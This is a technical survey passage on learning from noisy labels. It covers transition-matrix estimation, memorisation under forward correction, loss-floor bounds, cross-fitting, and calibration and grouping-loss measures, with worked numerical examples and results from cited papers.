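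Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, instead assume that the clean posterior is a softmax of linear functions of known features. With two classes, the clean posterior is an S-shaped logistic curve running from 0 to 1. Label flips compress this curve into a narrower range, so it is no longer logistic, and the noise can be inferred from its shape. Zhang, Tian and Li prove that T and η can both be identified from noisy labels under this assumption if no feature is redundant, and that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. If the assumed shape is wrong, the method can attribute a real pattern in the data to label noise.

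### Anchor points

The most common assumption is that the data contains anchor points, inputs that certainly belong to a particular class. At an anchor point for class i, the clean posterior is 1 for class i and 0 elsewhere, so the noisy posterior equals row i of T.

Patrini and colleagues turn this into a procedure that needs no clean labels. They first train a network on the noisy labels with ordinary cross-entropy. For each class, they find the input with the highest output for that class and use the network's output vector for that input as the class's row of T. They then train again with the corrected loss. On most datasets they use the 97th percentile instead of the maximum, which makes the estimate less dependent on a single extreme output.

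Estimating the flip rate from anchor points requires accurate outputs at the inputs where the network is most confident. If an overconfident network outputs 0.95 at its anchor points when the true noisy posterior is 0.8, the estimated flip rate is 5% instead of 20%. Correcting an output of 0.62 with that rate raises it only to 0.63.

Even with perfect noisy posteriors, the estimate of T is wrong if the anchors come from the wrong class. On CIFAR-100, Patrini and colleagues changed 60% of each class's labels to the next class in a small group of similar classes. The images most likely to have a given label then belong to the previous class, so the procedure assigns every row of T to the wrong class. Forward correction reached 68% accuracy with the exact T but only 16% with the estimate, slightly below plain cross-entropy at 17%.

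### Counting labels instead of reading outputs

*Dual T* (2020) relies less on the network's outputs by splitting T into two tables, linked by an intermediate class that follows the network's output distribution. The first table gives the probability of each intermediate class for each true class. The outputs at the anchor points supply this table without error, even if they are overconfident, because the outputs define the intermediate class. The second table gives the probability of each observed label for each intermediate class. It comes from counting, for instance, how many of the images that the network classifies as dogs are labelled "cat", "dog" and "fox". Multiplying the first table by the second gives T.

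Suppose the overconfident network above outputs 0.95 at its anchor points but nearly always picks the true class. If 20% of labels are flipped, about 80% of the inputs that it assigns to class 1 are labelled 1. The estimated chance that a class 1 input keeps its label is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. The estimated flip rate is 23%, much closer to the true 20% than the 5% estimated from the outputs alone.

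The split is exact only if the true class adds no information about the label once the intermediate class is known, which is rarely exactly true. The paper's theorem that the method reduces the error also assumes that the two new errors together are no larger than the one they replace, so the main support comes from the experiments. The estimates were better on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they could be worse on CIFAR-100 when there were few images per class. The counts also require a network that hasn't memorised its training labels, because otherwise its predictions would match those labels and the second table would show no noise. *Dual T* therefore holds out 20% of the data and uses the network from the point in training when its accuracy on the held-out data was highest.

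*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* estimates the matrix entirely from label counts. For each class, the method learns a rule that selects a group of inputs, of at least a minimum size, in which that label is as common as possible. It then counts the labels in the group. The rule has to rank inputs correctly but doesn't need to produce accurate probabilities.

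Estimating a posterior at a single point can require a very large amount of data. In ten dimensions, under a standard smoothness assumption, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many examples. In the paper's experiments, the anchor method's error levelled off as the data grew, while the new estimators' errors kept falling.

The guarantee is weaker on harder problems. The bound on the error for class j includes the share of accepted inputs that belong to other classes, multiplied by 2/(T_jj − m), where m is the highest probability that an input of another class gets the label j. For "cat" in our example, the multiplier is 2/(0.6 − 0.1) = 4. If 2% of the accepted photographs aren't cats, the bound is 0.08 plus sampling error, although the actual bias would be only about 0.01. On the CIFAR-100 labels described above, T_jj is 0.4 and m is 0.6, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

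### Total variation regularisation

Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama learn T and the classifier together rather than estimating η̃ on its own. Their method uses the fact that label noise brings the class probabilities of different inputs closer together, as measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability vectors. No transition matrix can increase this distance. For example, two inputs with clean posteriors of 0.7 and 0.1 for class 1 are 0.6 apart. If 20% of the labels in each class are flipped, their noisy posteriors are 0.62 and 0.26, which are 0.36 apart.

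Among all solutions that reproduce η̃, the clean posterior therefore has the largest average distance between the outputs for pairs of inputs. The method trains a network with the forward-corrected loss while updating its estimate of T, and adds a reward for larger distances between the outputs for random pairs of inputs. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama prove that the solution with the largest distances converges to the true T and the clean posterior as the data grows, provided the data has anchor points for every class, though the method doesn't have to find them. The correct label must also be the most common one for each class, because swapping the names of the classes would leave all the distances unchanged.

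They measured the total variation distance between the rows of the estimated and true matrices, where 0 is a perfect estimate. In the pair noise here, 40% of each class's labels change to one other class. The first row of the table shows the result of assuming that every label is correct.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% pair | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
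| No noise assumed | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Anchor points | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Dual T | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Total variation | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The anchor method did barely better than ignoring the noise, so it had found something close to the pair (T, identity). On CIFAR-10 with pair noise, total variation regularisation raised accuracy to 90%, from 65% with the anchor method. No method did well on CIFAR-100 with pair noise, where the lowest error, 0.29, came from a second version of total variation regularisation that updates T from counts.

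A good estimate of T doesn't guarantee good probabilities. The method rewards outputs that are far apart, which can encourage overconfidence, and Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama suggest recalibrating the network if its probabilities matter. The method can also overestimate the noise if no input's true label is certain. Suppose the clean posteriors range only from 0.05 to 0.95 and 20% of labels are flipped, so the noisy posteriors range from 0.23 to 0.77. The largest flip rate consistent with the data is then 23%, and using it gives an estimate of 0.72 for an input whose clean posterior is 0.70.

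### Noise that depends on the input

All of these methods assume that one matrix T applies to every input. If T varies with the input and there are ten classes, the noisy posterior at an input x provides 9 independent numbers, while T(x) and η(x) together have 99 unknowns. Data from different inputs can no longer be combined to determine T, because an anchor point gives the matrix only at that point.

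Anchor points are also the clearest examples of their classes, where labellers probably make the fewest mistakes, so a matrix estimated from them will tend to understate the noise elsewhere. If 10% of labels flip on clear photographs but 30% flip on a blurred one with a noisy posterior of 0.62, the anchor-based correction gives 0.65 when the clean posterior is 0.80.

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) has the same requirement as Menon and colleagues, that the two flip rates sum to less than 1 at every input. This makes each T(x) invertible but doesn't determine it. For example, a noisy posterior of 0.62 is consistent with any symmetric flip rate up to 38%.

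A tighter limit on the noise makes it possible to identify the most probable true class for at least some inputs. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, assume that an input outside a class gets that class's label with probability at most ρ. If ρ is 0.4 and the true-label probability of a class is η, its noisy posterior is at most η + 0.4(1 − η), which exceeds 0.7 only when η exceeds one half. Any class with a noisy posterior above 0.7 must therefore be the most probable one.

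Yang and colleagues collect such inputs and train a second network to predict, for each input, the probability of each observed label given the input's most probable class. They use these predictions for forward correction. This simplifies the problem because the most probable class is certain even when the true class isn't. However, the corrected network no longer estimates the clean posterior, because its ideal output is 1 for the most probable class and 0 for the rest, so the method suits classification but can't show how doubtful a label is.

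*MIND* (Ren, 2026) studies labels produced by other models, whose errors tend to follow features of the input, such as thin objects or flat surfaces in 3D scans. Ren assumes that every T(x) is a weighted mixture of a few basic matrices, one for each type of error, with weights that depend on the input. With ten classes and four types, the matrices have 360 free entries in total. Ren also assumes that each type has a region of the network's feature space where no other type occurs, and that in this region examples of each class get their correct label more often than any other label.

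Ren concludes that the matrices and weights are identifiable, but the argument has a gap. Within one region the noise follows a single matrix, so the original problem remains. The identity matrix also satisfies the condition that correct labels are the most common, so the pair (T, identity) is still possible. Ruling it out would require a further assumption, such as anchor points for every class within every region.

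*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods that assume one transition matrix T for all inputs do much worse on medical images when the noise depends on the input. Even with symmetric noise, the estimates of T became much less accurate once more than half of the labels were wrong, and classification accuracy also fell.

### What an error in T does to the probabilities

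Patrini and colleagues found that small errors in T had only a mild effect on accuracy. With two classes and symmetric noise, misestimating the flip rate leaves the most probable class unchanged as long as the true and estimated rates are both below 50%. The recovered probabilities are more sensitive, especially when the noise is heavy. For an input with a clean posterior of 0.70, estimating a 20% flip rate as 25% gives a recovered value of 0.74, while estimating a 40% flip rate as 45% gives 0.90.

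With asymmetric noise, a small error can also change the predicted class. Suppose annotators label 40% of cats as dogs, but we estimate 30% and get everything else right. The ambiguous photograph's noisy posterior of (0.35, 0.57, 0.08) then maps back to (0.42, 0.48, 0.10) instead of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). The predicted class changes from cat to dog, and the label confidence of "dog" rises from 0.63 to 0.76.

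Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Noisy Class Posterior with Part-level Labels for Noisy Label Learning*, point out that when T is estimated from a network's outputs, errors in the estimated noisy posterior affect both the estimate of T and the clean posterior calculated from it. In their example, a feathered monkey labelled "bird" teaches the network to rely on feathers and ignore the face. To counter this, they crop each image into five parts, label the parts with a network trained on the noisy data, and use those labels as additional training targets.

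A sample of inputs with both noisy and correct labels avoids much of this difficulty. If 20% of a class's labels are wrong, counting the errors in 400 examples from that class typically gives the rate to within 0.02. On Clothing1M, Patrini and colleagues used about 50,000 correctly labelled images to estimate T. Training on the million noisy images then reached 69.8% accuracy with forward correction and 68.9% without it. Training on the 50,000 correct labels alone reached 75.2%, and fine-tuning the forward-corrected network on those labels reached 80.4%.

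## What memorising noisy labels does to the outputs

The guarantees for plain cross-entropy and forward correction concern the expected loss over every label an input could have received. When a large network instead fits the one label each input has, the third premise, that the trained network is close to the minimiser of that expected loss, fails on the examples whose labels are in doubt.

### Why self-confidence goes to 1 on wrong labels

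Cross-entropy pushes the output for every recorded label towards 1, whether or not the label is correct, unless similar inputs with other labels pull it back. In the earlier example of 100 similar inputs, 62 have the label 1 and 38 have the label 0. A network that can't tell these inputs apart minimises its loss by giving label 1 a probability of 0.62 on all of them, for an average loss of 0.66. A larger network can tell them apart by some accidental detail, such as a patch of background, so it can output nearly 1 for every recorded label and bring its loss close to 0.

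Of those 100 labels, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, but all of them now have a self-confidence close to 1. The formula for label confidence can't correct this. With 20% flips, no noisy posterior exceeds 0.8, and entering an output of 1 gives r = 1.07, which isn't a probability.

Real networks approach this limit gradually, because the gradient from each example shrinks as the network fits it. If the network fitted the wrong labels later than the right ones, its outputs for them may stay slightly lower for some time. Ranking examples by output can therefore still help identify wrong labels after the output values have stopped being meaningful as confidence.

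### What is known about memorisation

In 2017 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit labels chosen at random, and Arpit and colleagues found that networks often learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) traces the use of early stopping against label noise to this delay before memorisation.

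Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured memorisation directly in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a network with about 670,000 parameters on 60,000 handwritten digits, after giving wrong labels to between 0% and 100% of them. They then calculated how much the predictions reveal about the recorded label beyond what the true class reveals. If label errors depend only on the class, a network that hasn't memorised any particular label scores zero. On the training images, the score was above the chance range at 99% of the checks after memorisation began. On test images with freshly drawn wrong labels, it stayed within the chance range at 93% of the checks.

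When every training label was wrong, the network classified only 0.5% of the test digits correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing. This matches the noisy posterior, which gives the true class a probability of 0 and each of the other nine classes 1/9. On new images, the predictions followed the distribution of the labels. Memorisation was not quite complete in the main experiments, where no network trained on wrong labels reached 99.9% accuracy on them within 200 epochs (passes through the data).

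The harm from memorisation varies with the network. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs, plus 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. In smaller or shallower networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the network memorised the cars. The larger, deeper convolutional networks were most accurate after they had fitted every random label. The same happened when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars, although the noise was light because about half of those labels were right by chance. In a simpler model that they also analyse, the best time to stop training can be early or never, depending on how strongly the model favours the shared rule over the capacity to fit individual labels.

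The order of the phases can also reverse. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers, using the whole dataset at every step, fitted the wrong answers before the right ones. A small network did the same on handwritten digits. In this kind of training, a wrongly labelled example can change the weights more than a correctly labelled one.

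### Forward correction with the exact transition matrix

Forward correction can lose its advantage over plain cross-entropy even when the noise transition matrix T is known exactly, although many researchers blame its disappointing results on errors in estimating T. Feng and colleagues supplied the exact T and trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 800 epochs. Test accuracy peaked early, above that of plain cross-entropy, then fell until the correction gave no benefit. The advantage at the peak was larger on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to its finer and more ambiguous classes.

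They explain the rise and fall by comparing two end states. In the ideal case, training reaches the minimum of the expected loss, where plain cross-entropy gives the noisy posterior and forward correction gives the clean one. For the ambiguous photograph, the corrected network predicts "cat" with confidence 0.50 and is right half the time. The uncorrected network predicts "dog" with confidence 0.57 and is right 40% of the time. Feng and colleagues prove that, in general, the corrected network is at least as accurate and has zero calibration error. Correction improves accuracy only on inputs where the noise changes which class is most probable, but it can also improve calibration on inputs where the predicted class stays the same.

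In the overfitted case, the training set contains every possible input once, with a single noisy label, and the network minimises the loss on each example separately. With plain cross-entropy, the network then assigns probability 1 to the recorded label. Forward correction minimises −ln Σ_k T_kỹ p_k, where the sum is an average of the entries in column ỹ of T, weighted by the output probabilities p_k. This average is largest when all the weight is on the largest entry, so the network again assigns probability 1 to one class.

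For our cat, dog and fox annotators, the largest entry in every column is on the diagonal. A network that memorises with forward correction therefore reproduces the recorded labels, exactly as an uncorrected one does. The same holds for symmetric noise below the usual limit. It can fail even when every row of T has its largest entry on the diagonal, as in this example from Feng and colleagues:

| True class | Labelled bird | Labelled dog | Labelled cat |
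|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The largest entry in the "dog" column is for birds, so the memorising network predicts "bird" for every example labelled "dog". It predicts "dog" for every example labelled "cat", and it never predicts "cat".

In the overfitted case, every prediction has confidence 1, so the calibration error is 1 minus the accuracy. If 20% of the memorised labels are wrong, the calibration error is 0.20.

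The accuracy in this theorem is the share of training labels that are right, because the theorem assumes that every input appears in the training set. For the ambiguous photograph it is 74%, higher than the 50% achievable from the image alone, because the annotators knew something the image doesn't show. The formula explains the collapse of the outputs on the training set better than it predicts test accuracy. In Toner and Storkey's experiments, networks trained with plain cross-entropy reached 67% accuracy on clean test digits when 60% of the training labels were wrong.

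### The push from a single label

The slope of the forward-corrected loss in the logit for class k is p_k − q_k, where q is the reverse posterior, the probability of each true class given the input and the recorded label. Plain cross-entropy uses 1 in place of q_k for the recorded label. For the ambiguous photograph labelled "dog", the slope on the dog logit is −0.23 with the correction and −0.60 without it. Feng and colleagues describe this as a softening that steers the network towards the ideal outputs midway through training.

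The softening doesn't last because q depends on the network's own output. With two classes and 20% of labels flipped, the target is 0.90 when the output for the recorded label is 0.70, 0.97 when it is 0.90, and 0.997 when it is 0.99. The target stays above the output until both reach 1.

Several labels for the same input would stop this. If 62 of 100 labels are 1 and 38 are 0, an output of 0.70 for class 1 gives a target of 0.90 when the label is 1 and 0.37 when it is 0. The average target is 0.70, so the upward and downward pushes on the output cancel at the clean posterior. The correction depends on this cancellation, which a single label can't provide.

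Feng and colleagues add that a network may not reach the minimum of the corrected loss, because the softmax makes the slopes tiny near any output that gives one class probability 1. In the bird, dog and cat example, suppose the network outputs 0.99 for "dog" and 0.01 for "bird" on an example labelled "dog". The corrected loss is lower for "bird", but the slope that would lower the "dog" output is only 0.001, so the network can stay stuck on a label it memorised early.

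They also prove that a noisy label carries less information than a clean one about which process generated the data. For an input that certainly belongs to one of two equally likely classes, a clean label carries one bit, while a label with a 20% flip rate carries 0.28 bits and one with a 40% flip rate carries 0.03. Noisy datasets are therefore effectively much smaller. The missing information doesn't by itself explain memorisation, since large networks also drive self-confidence towards 1 on clean labels.

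### Frozen encoders and repeated labels

To get closer to the ideal case, Feng and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of a pretrained encoder, a network that had already learned to extract useful features from images. The classifier has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it is less able to memorise noisy labels. In this setup, forward correction improved accuracy, mostly at high noise rates, and improved calibration more consistently.

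They next combined the correction with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and either froze the pretrained encoder or trained it too. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with symmetric noise on the CIFAR datasets. DivideMix, a method that separates probably clean examples from the rest, is included for comparison.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 90% | Clothing1M |
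|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward correction alone | 86.8 | 79.8 | 42.9 | 10.2 | 69.8 |
| With Mixup and a frozen encoder | 88.1 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 61.9 |
| With Mixup and a trained encoder | 95.6 | 88.8 | 68.5 | 16.2 | 72.2 |
| DivideMix | 96.1 | 94.6 | 76.0 | 31.5 | 74.8 |

Freezing the encoder helped a lot when most labels were wrong. On Clothing1M it lowered accuracy to below even plain cross-entropy at 69.0%, presumably because the features suited the task poorly. The selection method DivideMix was ahead in three of these five columns, although Feng and colleagues call their versions fully competitive with such methods.

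Their last experiment gave each CIFAR-10 image between one and ten noisy labels. They compared forward correction using the exact T with training on a perfectly selected clean subset. As the number of labels per image grew, forward correction approached the accuracy of perfect selection, and its calibration error was markedly lower.

Even ten labels for an image give only a rough estimate of its probabilities. A flexible network that fits these labels exactly under plain cross-entropy outputs the observed proportion of each label. If the noisy posterior is 0.62, that proportion has a standard error of 0.15, and correcting it for 20% label flips raises the standard error to 0.26.

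### Overconfident and underconfident outputs

Memorisation distorts estimates of the noisy posterior more than estimates of the clean one. For an input whose class is certain, the clean posterior is 1, so an output of 0.99 is off by 0.01. If half the labels are wrong, the noisy posterior for the true class is 0.5, and the same output is off by 0.49.

The three-cluster experiment by Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama fits this pattern, but they only plotted the outputs and didn't measure the difference. Their tests of the anchor-point method, which estimates T from a network's most confident outputs, allow a rough calculation of it. On CIFAR-10, the error in the estimated T was 0.00 with clean labels and 0.48 with 50% symmetric noise. If all of the excess probability was on the recorded label's class, the network was outputting about 0.98 where the noisy posterior was 0.50. The same calculation for MNIST,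 where the error was 0.34, gives an output of about 0.84.

Noise can also leave a network underconfident. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), models trained on clean labels had an average confidence 6.6 percentage points above their accuracy. With 10%, 20% and 40% symmetric label noise, average confidence was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below accuracy. A network close to the noisy posterior would behave this way, because even for an obvious input its ideal confidence is only 1 minus the noise rate. The experiment had only one run at each noise level. The trainer also adjusted the outputs using held-out labels that contained the same errors, which may have caused part of the underconfidence.

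Whether the model is underconfident or overconfident thus depends on how far training has moved from fitting the distribution of labels to fitting the individual labels. During this shift, the average calibration error can be small by accident. At 10% label noise, it was 6.4%, slightly better than the 7.0% of models trained on clean labels, even though the model was clearly underconfident.

### The loss floor

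The average training loss can reveal memorisation that can't be detected from the individual outputs. Toner and Storkey start from a lower bound, which is that even a perfect model's expected loss on noisy labels can't fall below the average entropy of the noisy posterior.

Suppose there are two classes, every input's true class is certain, and 40% of labels flip. The best model that hasn't seen the training labels gives the true class a noisy-label probability of 0.6, for an expected loss of −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673. The training loss can fall to 0 with plain cross-entropy, but only to −ln 0.6 = 0.511 with forward correction, because the corrected probability of any label is at most 0.6. It reaches 0.511 only when the model gives every recorded label probability 1 before the correction, which is complete memorisation.

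If a model outputs the true probabilities of the noisy labels, its average loss on a particular dataset can fall slightly below 0.673 by chance. With 50,000 training examples, the standard deviation of that average is about 0.0009, so a training loss of 0.66 would be nearly conclusive evidence that the network had fitted individual labels.

Toner and Storkey turn the floor into a training method. They replace the average loss on each batch of examples with its absolute distance from a bound B:

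bounded loss = |average batch loss − B|.

While the batch loss is above B, training proceeds as usual. If it falls below B, the sign of the gradient reverses, and the next step raises the loss again. To choose B, they assume that every input has one certain class and that the noise is symmetric with rate ε, which gives

B = −(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) − ε ln(ε/(K − 1))

for both plain and forward-corrected cross-entropy. At 40% noise, B is 0.673 with two classes and 1.55 with ten. The method requires an estimate of the noise rate but not the whole transition matrix. These are its test accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise:

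| Loss | Without the bound | With the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59.9% | 76.0% |
| Forward correction | 75.1% | 82.2% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 59.0% | 84.7% |

Across all their experiments, the bound helped in 82% of cases. When they varied the assumed noise rate, accuracy peaked near the true one.

Symmetric noise has the highest entropy for a given error rate, so B is too high for other kinds of noise. If 40% of the labels in each of ten classes change to one particular other class, the true lower limit on the loss is 0.673 rather than 1.55, so training stops too early. With plain cross-entropy, the bound lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise and on a handwritten character dataset whose noise depended on the input.

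Ambiguous inputs cause the opposite error. If the clean posterior is 0.7 everywhere and 20% of labels flip, the true floor is 0.664, but the formula gives 0.50, so a model trained down to that value can still memorise noisy labels. Toner and Storkey found that slightly overestimating the noise rate often helped, and they suspect this is because the formula ignores ambiguity.

The bound's main weakness as a guide to confidence in individual labels is that it controls only an average. A network that has memorised half of its labels, with a loss of 0 on each, and has an average loss of 1.35 on the other half also has an overall average of about 0.673. Its outputs would be useless on the first half and badly wrong on the second.

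### Remedies when the goal is confidence

To get good predictions, one can stop training early, limit the loss or freeze part of the network, and judge the result by its accuracy. Measuring confidence in the training labels also requires that an example's own label not influence its score, which only held-out scoring ensures directly.

Cross-fitting gives every example a held-out score. The usual procedure divides the data into, say, five parts, trains five networks on four parts each, and scores each part with the network that didn't train on it. Statisticians also use cross-fitting to avoid bias when one dataset has to serve two purposes, as *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) does when estimating odds ratios. Baygorrea and Gomes's near-zero scores on test images support using cross-fitting to protect against memorising the label being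 scored.

Cross-fitting doesn't prevent each network from memorising the four parts it trains on. In the extreme case, a network would give every held-out input probability 1 for the label of a similar training example. On the 100 inputs with 62 labels of 1 and 38 of 0, the recorded label would then get a score of 0 about 47 times. About 77% of those 47 labels would be right, compared with 80% overall, so the scores would be almost useless for finding wrong labels. Cross-fitting therefore works best when each network's training also stops early.

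The outputs also depend on when training stops. Held-out cross-entropy on noisy labels is a better stopping criterion than accuracy, and it needs no clean labels. Accuracy can peak after complete memorisation, as it did in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's larger networks. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so the held-out loss is lowest when the outputs are closest on average, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the noisy posterior.

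Baygorrea and Gomes tested a rule for stopping training early that needs no held-out data. It stops training when the outputs are, on average, furthest from both uniform probabilities and complete certainty, as measured by statistical complexity. Between 20% and 80% noise, it lost 16.3 percentage points less accuracy than training to the end or stopping when the loss levels off, whichever did better. It matched established rules up to 40% noise but did much worse at 60% and above. Since they scored the rules by accuracy, the results don't show which one gives the best probabilities.

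Held-out scores may not be worth the extra training for every purpose. Pickler and colleagues found that scores from networks trained on the same examples they scored usually detected wrong labels at least as well as cross-fitted scores. They suggest that each fold's network is weaker because it sees less data, and that scores from different networks aren't always comparable, since one network may be more confident overall. In three of their datasets, the networks had clearly memorised wrong labels, and methods that relied on a single snapshot of the network performed badly. Outputs on the training set can therefore be good enough for ranking labels while memorisation is limited, but using them as probabilities is much riskier.

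Cross-fitting also can't remove errors that are part of the noisy posterior. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines 400,000 labelled documents in which unclear category boundaries led to frequent errors in the same direction. A model trained on these labels learned the mistaken convention and gave the wrong labels high confidence. According to the audit, people had to review documents to establish the error rate.

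Freezing a pretrained encoder reduces memorisation, and Feng and colleagues' calibration results favour it, but a linear classifier trained on the frozen features can still overfit. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained such classifiers on features from three encoders, with noisy CIFAR-10 labels. At 40% noise, keeping only the directions in which the features varied most raised clean accuracy by up to 36 percentage points over a default classifier that used every direction. A carefully tuned classifier that used every direction did better still, so the default classifier's low accuracy was largely due to its settings.

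Frozen features don't protect against systematic errors either. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tests a common cleaning step, keeping the examples with the lowest loss. When this step kept about 60% of the examples under asymmetric noise, only 68.4% of their labels were correct.

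## Calibration on average and confidence in a single example

A network can fail to minimise its expected loss without memorising anything, because its design may be too limited to represent the true class probabilities. The model in the earlier example can't distinguish two equally common kinds of input, with class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, so it outputs 0.7 for both. This output is wrong by 0.2 on every input, yet it is calibrated, because 70% of the inputs that get 0.7 belong to the class. Calibration describes groups of inputs, so it doesn't establish the third premise, that the trained network is close to the minimiser on each input.

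### Calibrated probabilities and expected calibration error

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives three definitions of calibration for more than two classes. Joint calibration requires that, among all inputs with the same output vector, each class occurs as often as the vector indicates. Classwise calibration applies the same condition to each class's output separately, and top-label calibration applies it only to the highest output.

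Most published measurements use top-label calibration, which is of limited use for judging labels. Suppose a network outputs (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) for a group of inputs whose classes occur 70%, 5% and 25% of the time. It is perfectly top-label calibrated on this group, but the third class is five times as common as the network predicts. A suspect label is usually not the network's first choice, so top-label calibration usually doesn't test the probability the network gives it.

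The standard measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighting each bin by its size. For example, suppose 60 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while 40 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 26 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A variant, adaptive ECE, puts the same number of predictions in each bin.

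Errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel, so binning tends to understate the calibration error. Without bins, a tiny change in the outputs can change the ECE a lot. Suppose half the inputs certainly belong to class 1 and half certainly don't. A network that outputs 0.5 for all of them has an ECE of 0. If its outputs move to 0.501 for class 1 and 0.499 for the rest, the ECE jumps to 0.499, although the predictions have, if anything, improved.

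Under class-conditional noise, η̃ = Tᵀη holds at each input, so it also holds for the averages over all inputs with the same output vector. If that vector is jointly calibrated for the observed labels and T is exact, the formula for label confidence r gives the share of correct labels among those inputs.

That share can be far from the truth for any one label. Suppose 20% of labels flip between two classes, and a network outputs 0.7 for class 1 on a group of inputs, half with a noisy posterior of 0.8 and half with 0.6. For an input in this group labelled 0, the formula gives r = 0.44, which is the correct average. But an input with a noisy posterior of 0.8 certainly belongs to class 1, so its label 0 is wrong. For the other half, the label 0 is right with probability 0.67. Someone checking labels would want to separate these two cases but can't do so from the network's output, which is the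 same for both.

### The spread within a confidence level

The average of a proper loss splits into parts that show where such errors come from. In the opening example, let y be 1 if the input belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, and use the squared error (p − y)². If the model outputs 0.8 instead of 0.7 for every input, its average loss is 0.22, which has three parts:

- Calibration loss is the squared gap between the output and the actual frequency in the group, (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01.
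- Grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities within the group, which is 0.2² = 0.04 because each is 0.2 away from their mean.
- Irreducible loss comes from the randomness of the classes themselves, and is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.17.

Grouping loss and irreducible loss together make up the refinement error. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove that refinement error is the lowest loss that any function of the outputs can reach, and that calibration error is the loss such a function can remove. In the example, replacing 0.8 with 0.7 lowers the loss by 0.01. No function of the output can lower it further, because it would have to assign different values to identical outputs.

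Calibration error and refinement error can reach their minimums at different epochs, as they did in a network that Berta and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss was therefore a compromise that was best for neither. They recommend stopping when the held-out loss after a simple recalibration is lowest, then recalibrating the chosen network. This improves on the earlier advice to stop at the lowest held-out cross-entropy, because overconfidence that is easy to correct later no longer affects the choice of epoch.

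Grouping loss is hard to measure because it depends on true probabilities that nobody observes, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They use a decision tree to split the predictions at one confidence level into regions based on the network's internal features, then compare the regions' accuracy on data that the tree did not use. If predictions made with confidence 0.7 fall equally into two regions, and are right 60% of the time in one and 80% in the other, the network is calibrated at that level but the true probabilities vary. The method subtracts the differences expected from chance and from binning.

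Most of 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet had a substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object as paintings, toys, tattoos or origami. After recalibration, the confidence of a convolutional network called ConvNeXt matched its accuracy on average, but the network was strongly overconfident in one of two regions and underconfident in the other. Recalibration left the grouping loss unchanged. On ordinary ImageNet images, the classifiers had little or no grouping loss. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed a similar pattern, with no evidence of grouping loss on five topics it had trained on and clear evidence on five it had not.

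A low estimate is weaker evidence than a high one, because the tree can miss differences within its regions. Still, the results suggest that calibrated outputs are safest on inputs like those in the training data. Web image collections, where wrong labels are common, often include unusual images. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same estimator to the confidence scores of language models, which can likewise be too high for some questions and too low for others even when the calibration error is zero.

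### When minimising a proper loss gives calibrated outputs

Training with a proper loss is not always enough to make a model calibrated, though many people believe it is. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) cites the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, which claims that it is enough for logistic regression. The paper gives a simple counterexample in which the two classes are equally common and each input is a single number x. Class 0 is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and class 1 between −1 and 3. Below −1 every input belongs to class 0, above 1 every input belongs to class 1, and in between each class has probability one half.

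Logistic regression has to fit an S-shaped curve to these three flat steps. With unlimited data, the curve with the lowest cross-entropy is the sigmoid of about 1.45x:

| x | True probability of class 1 | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
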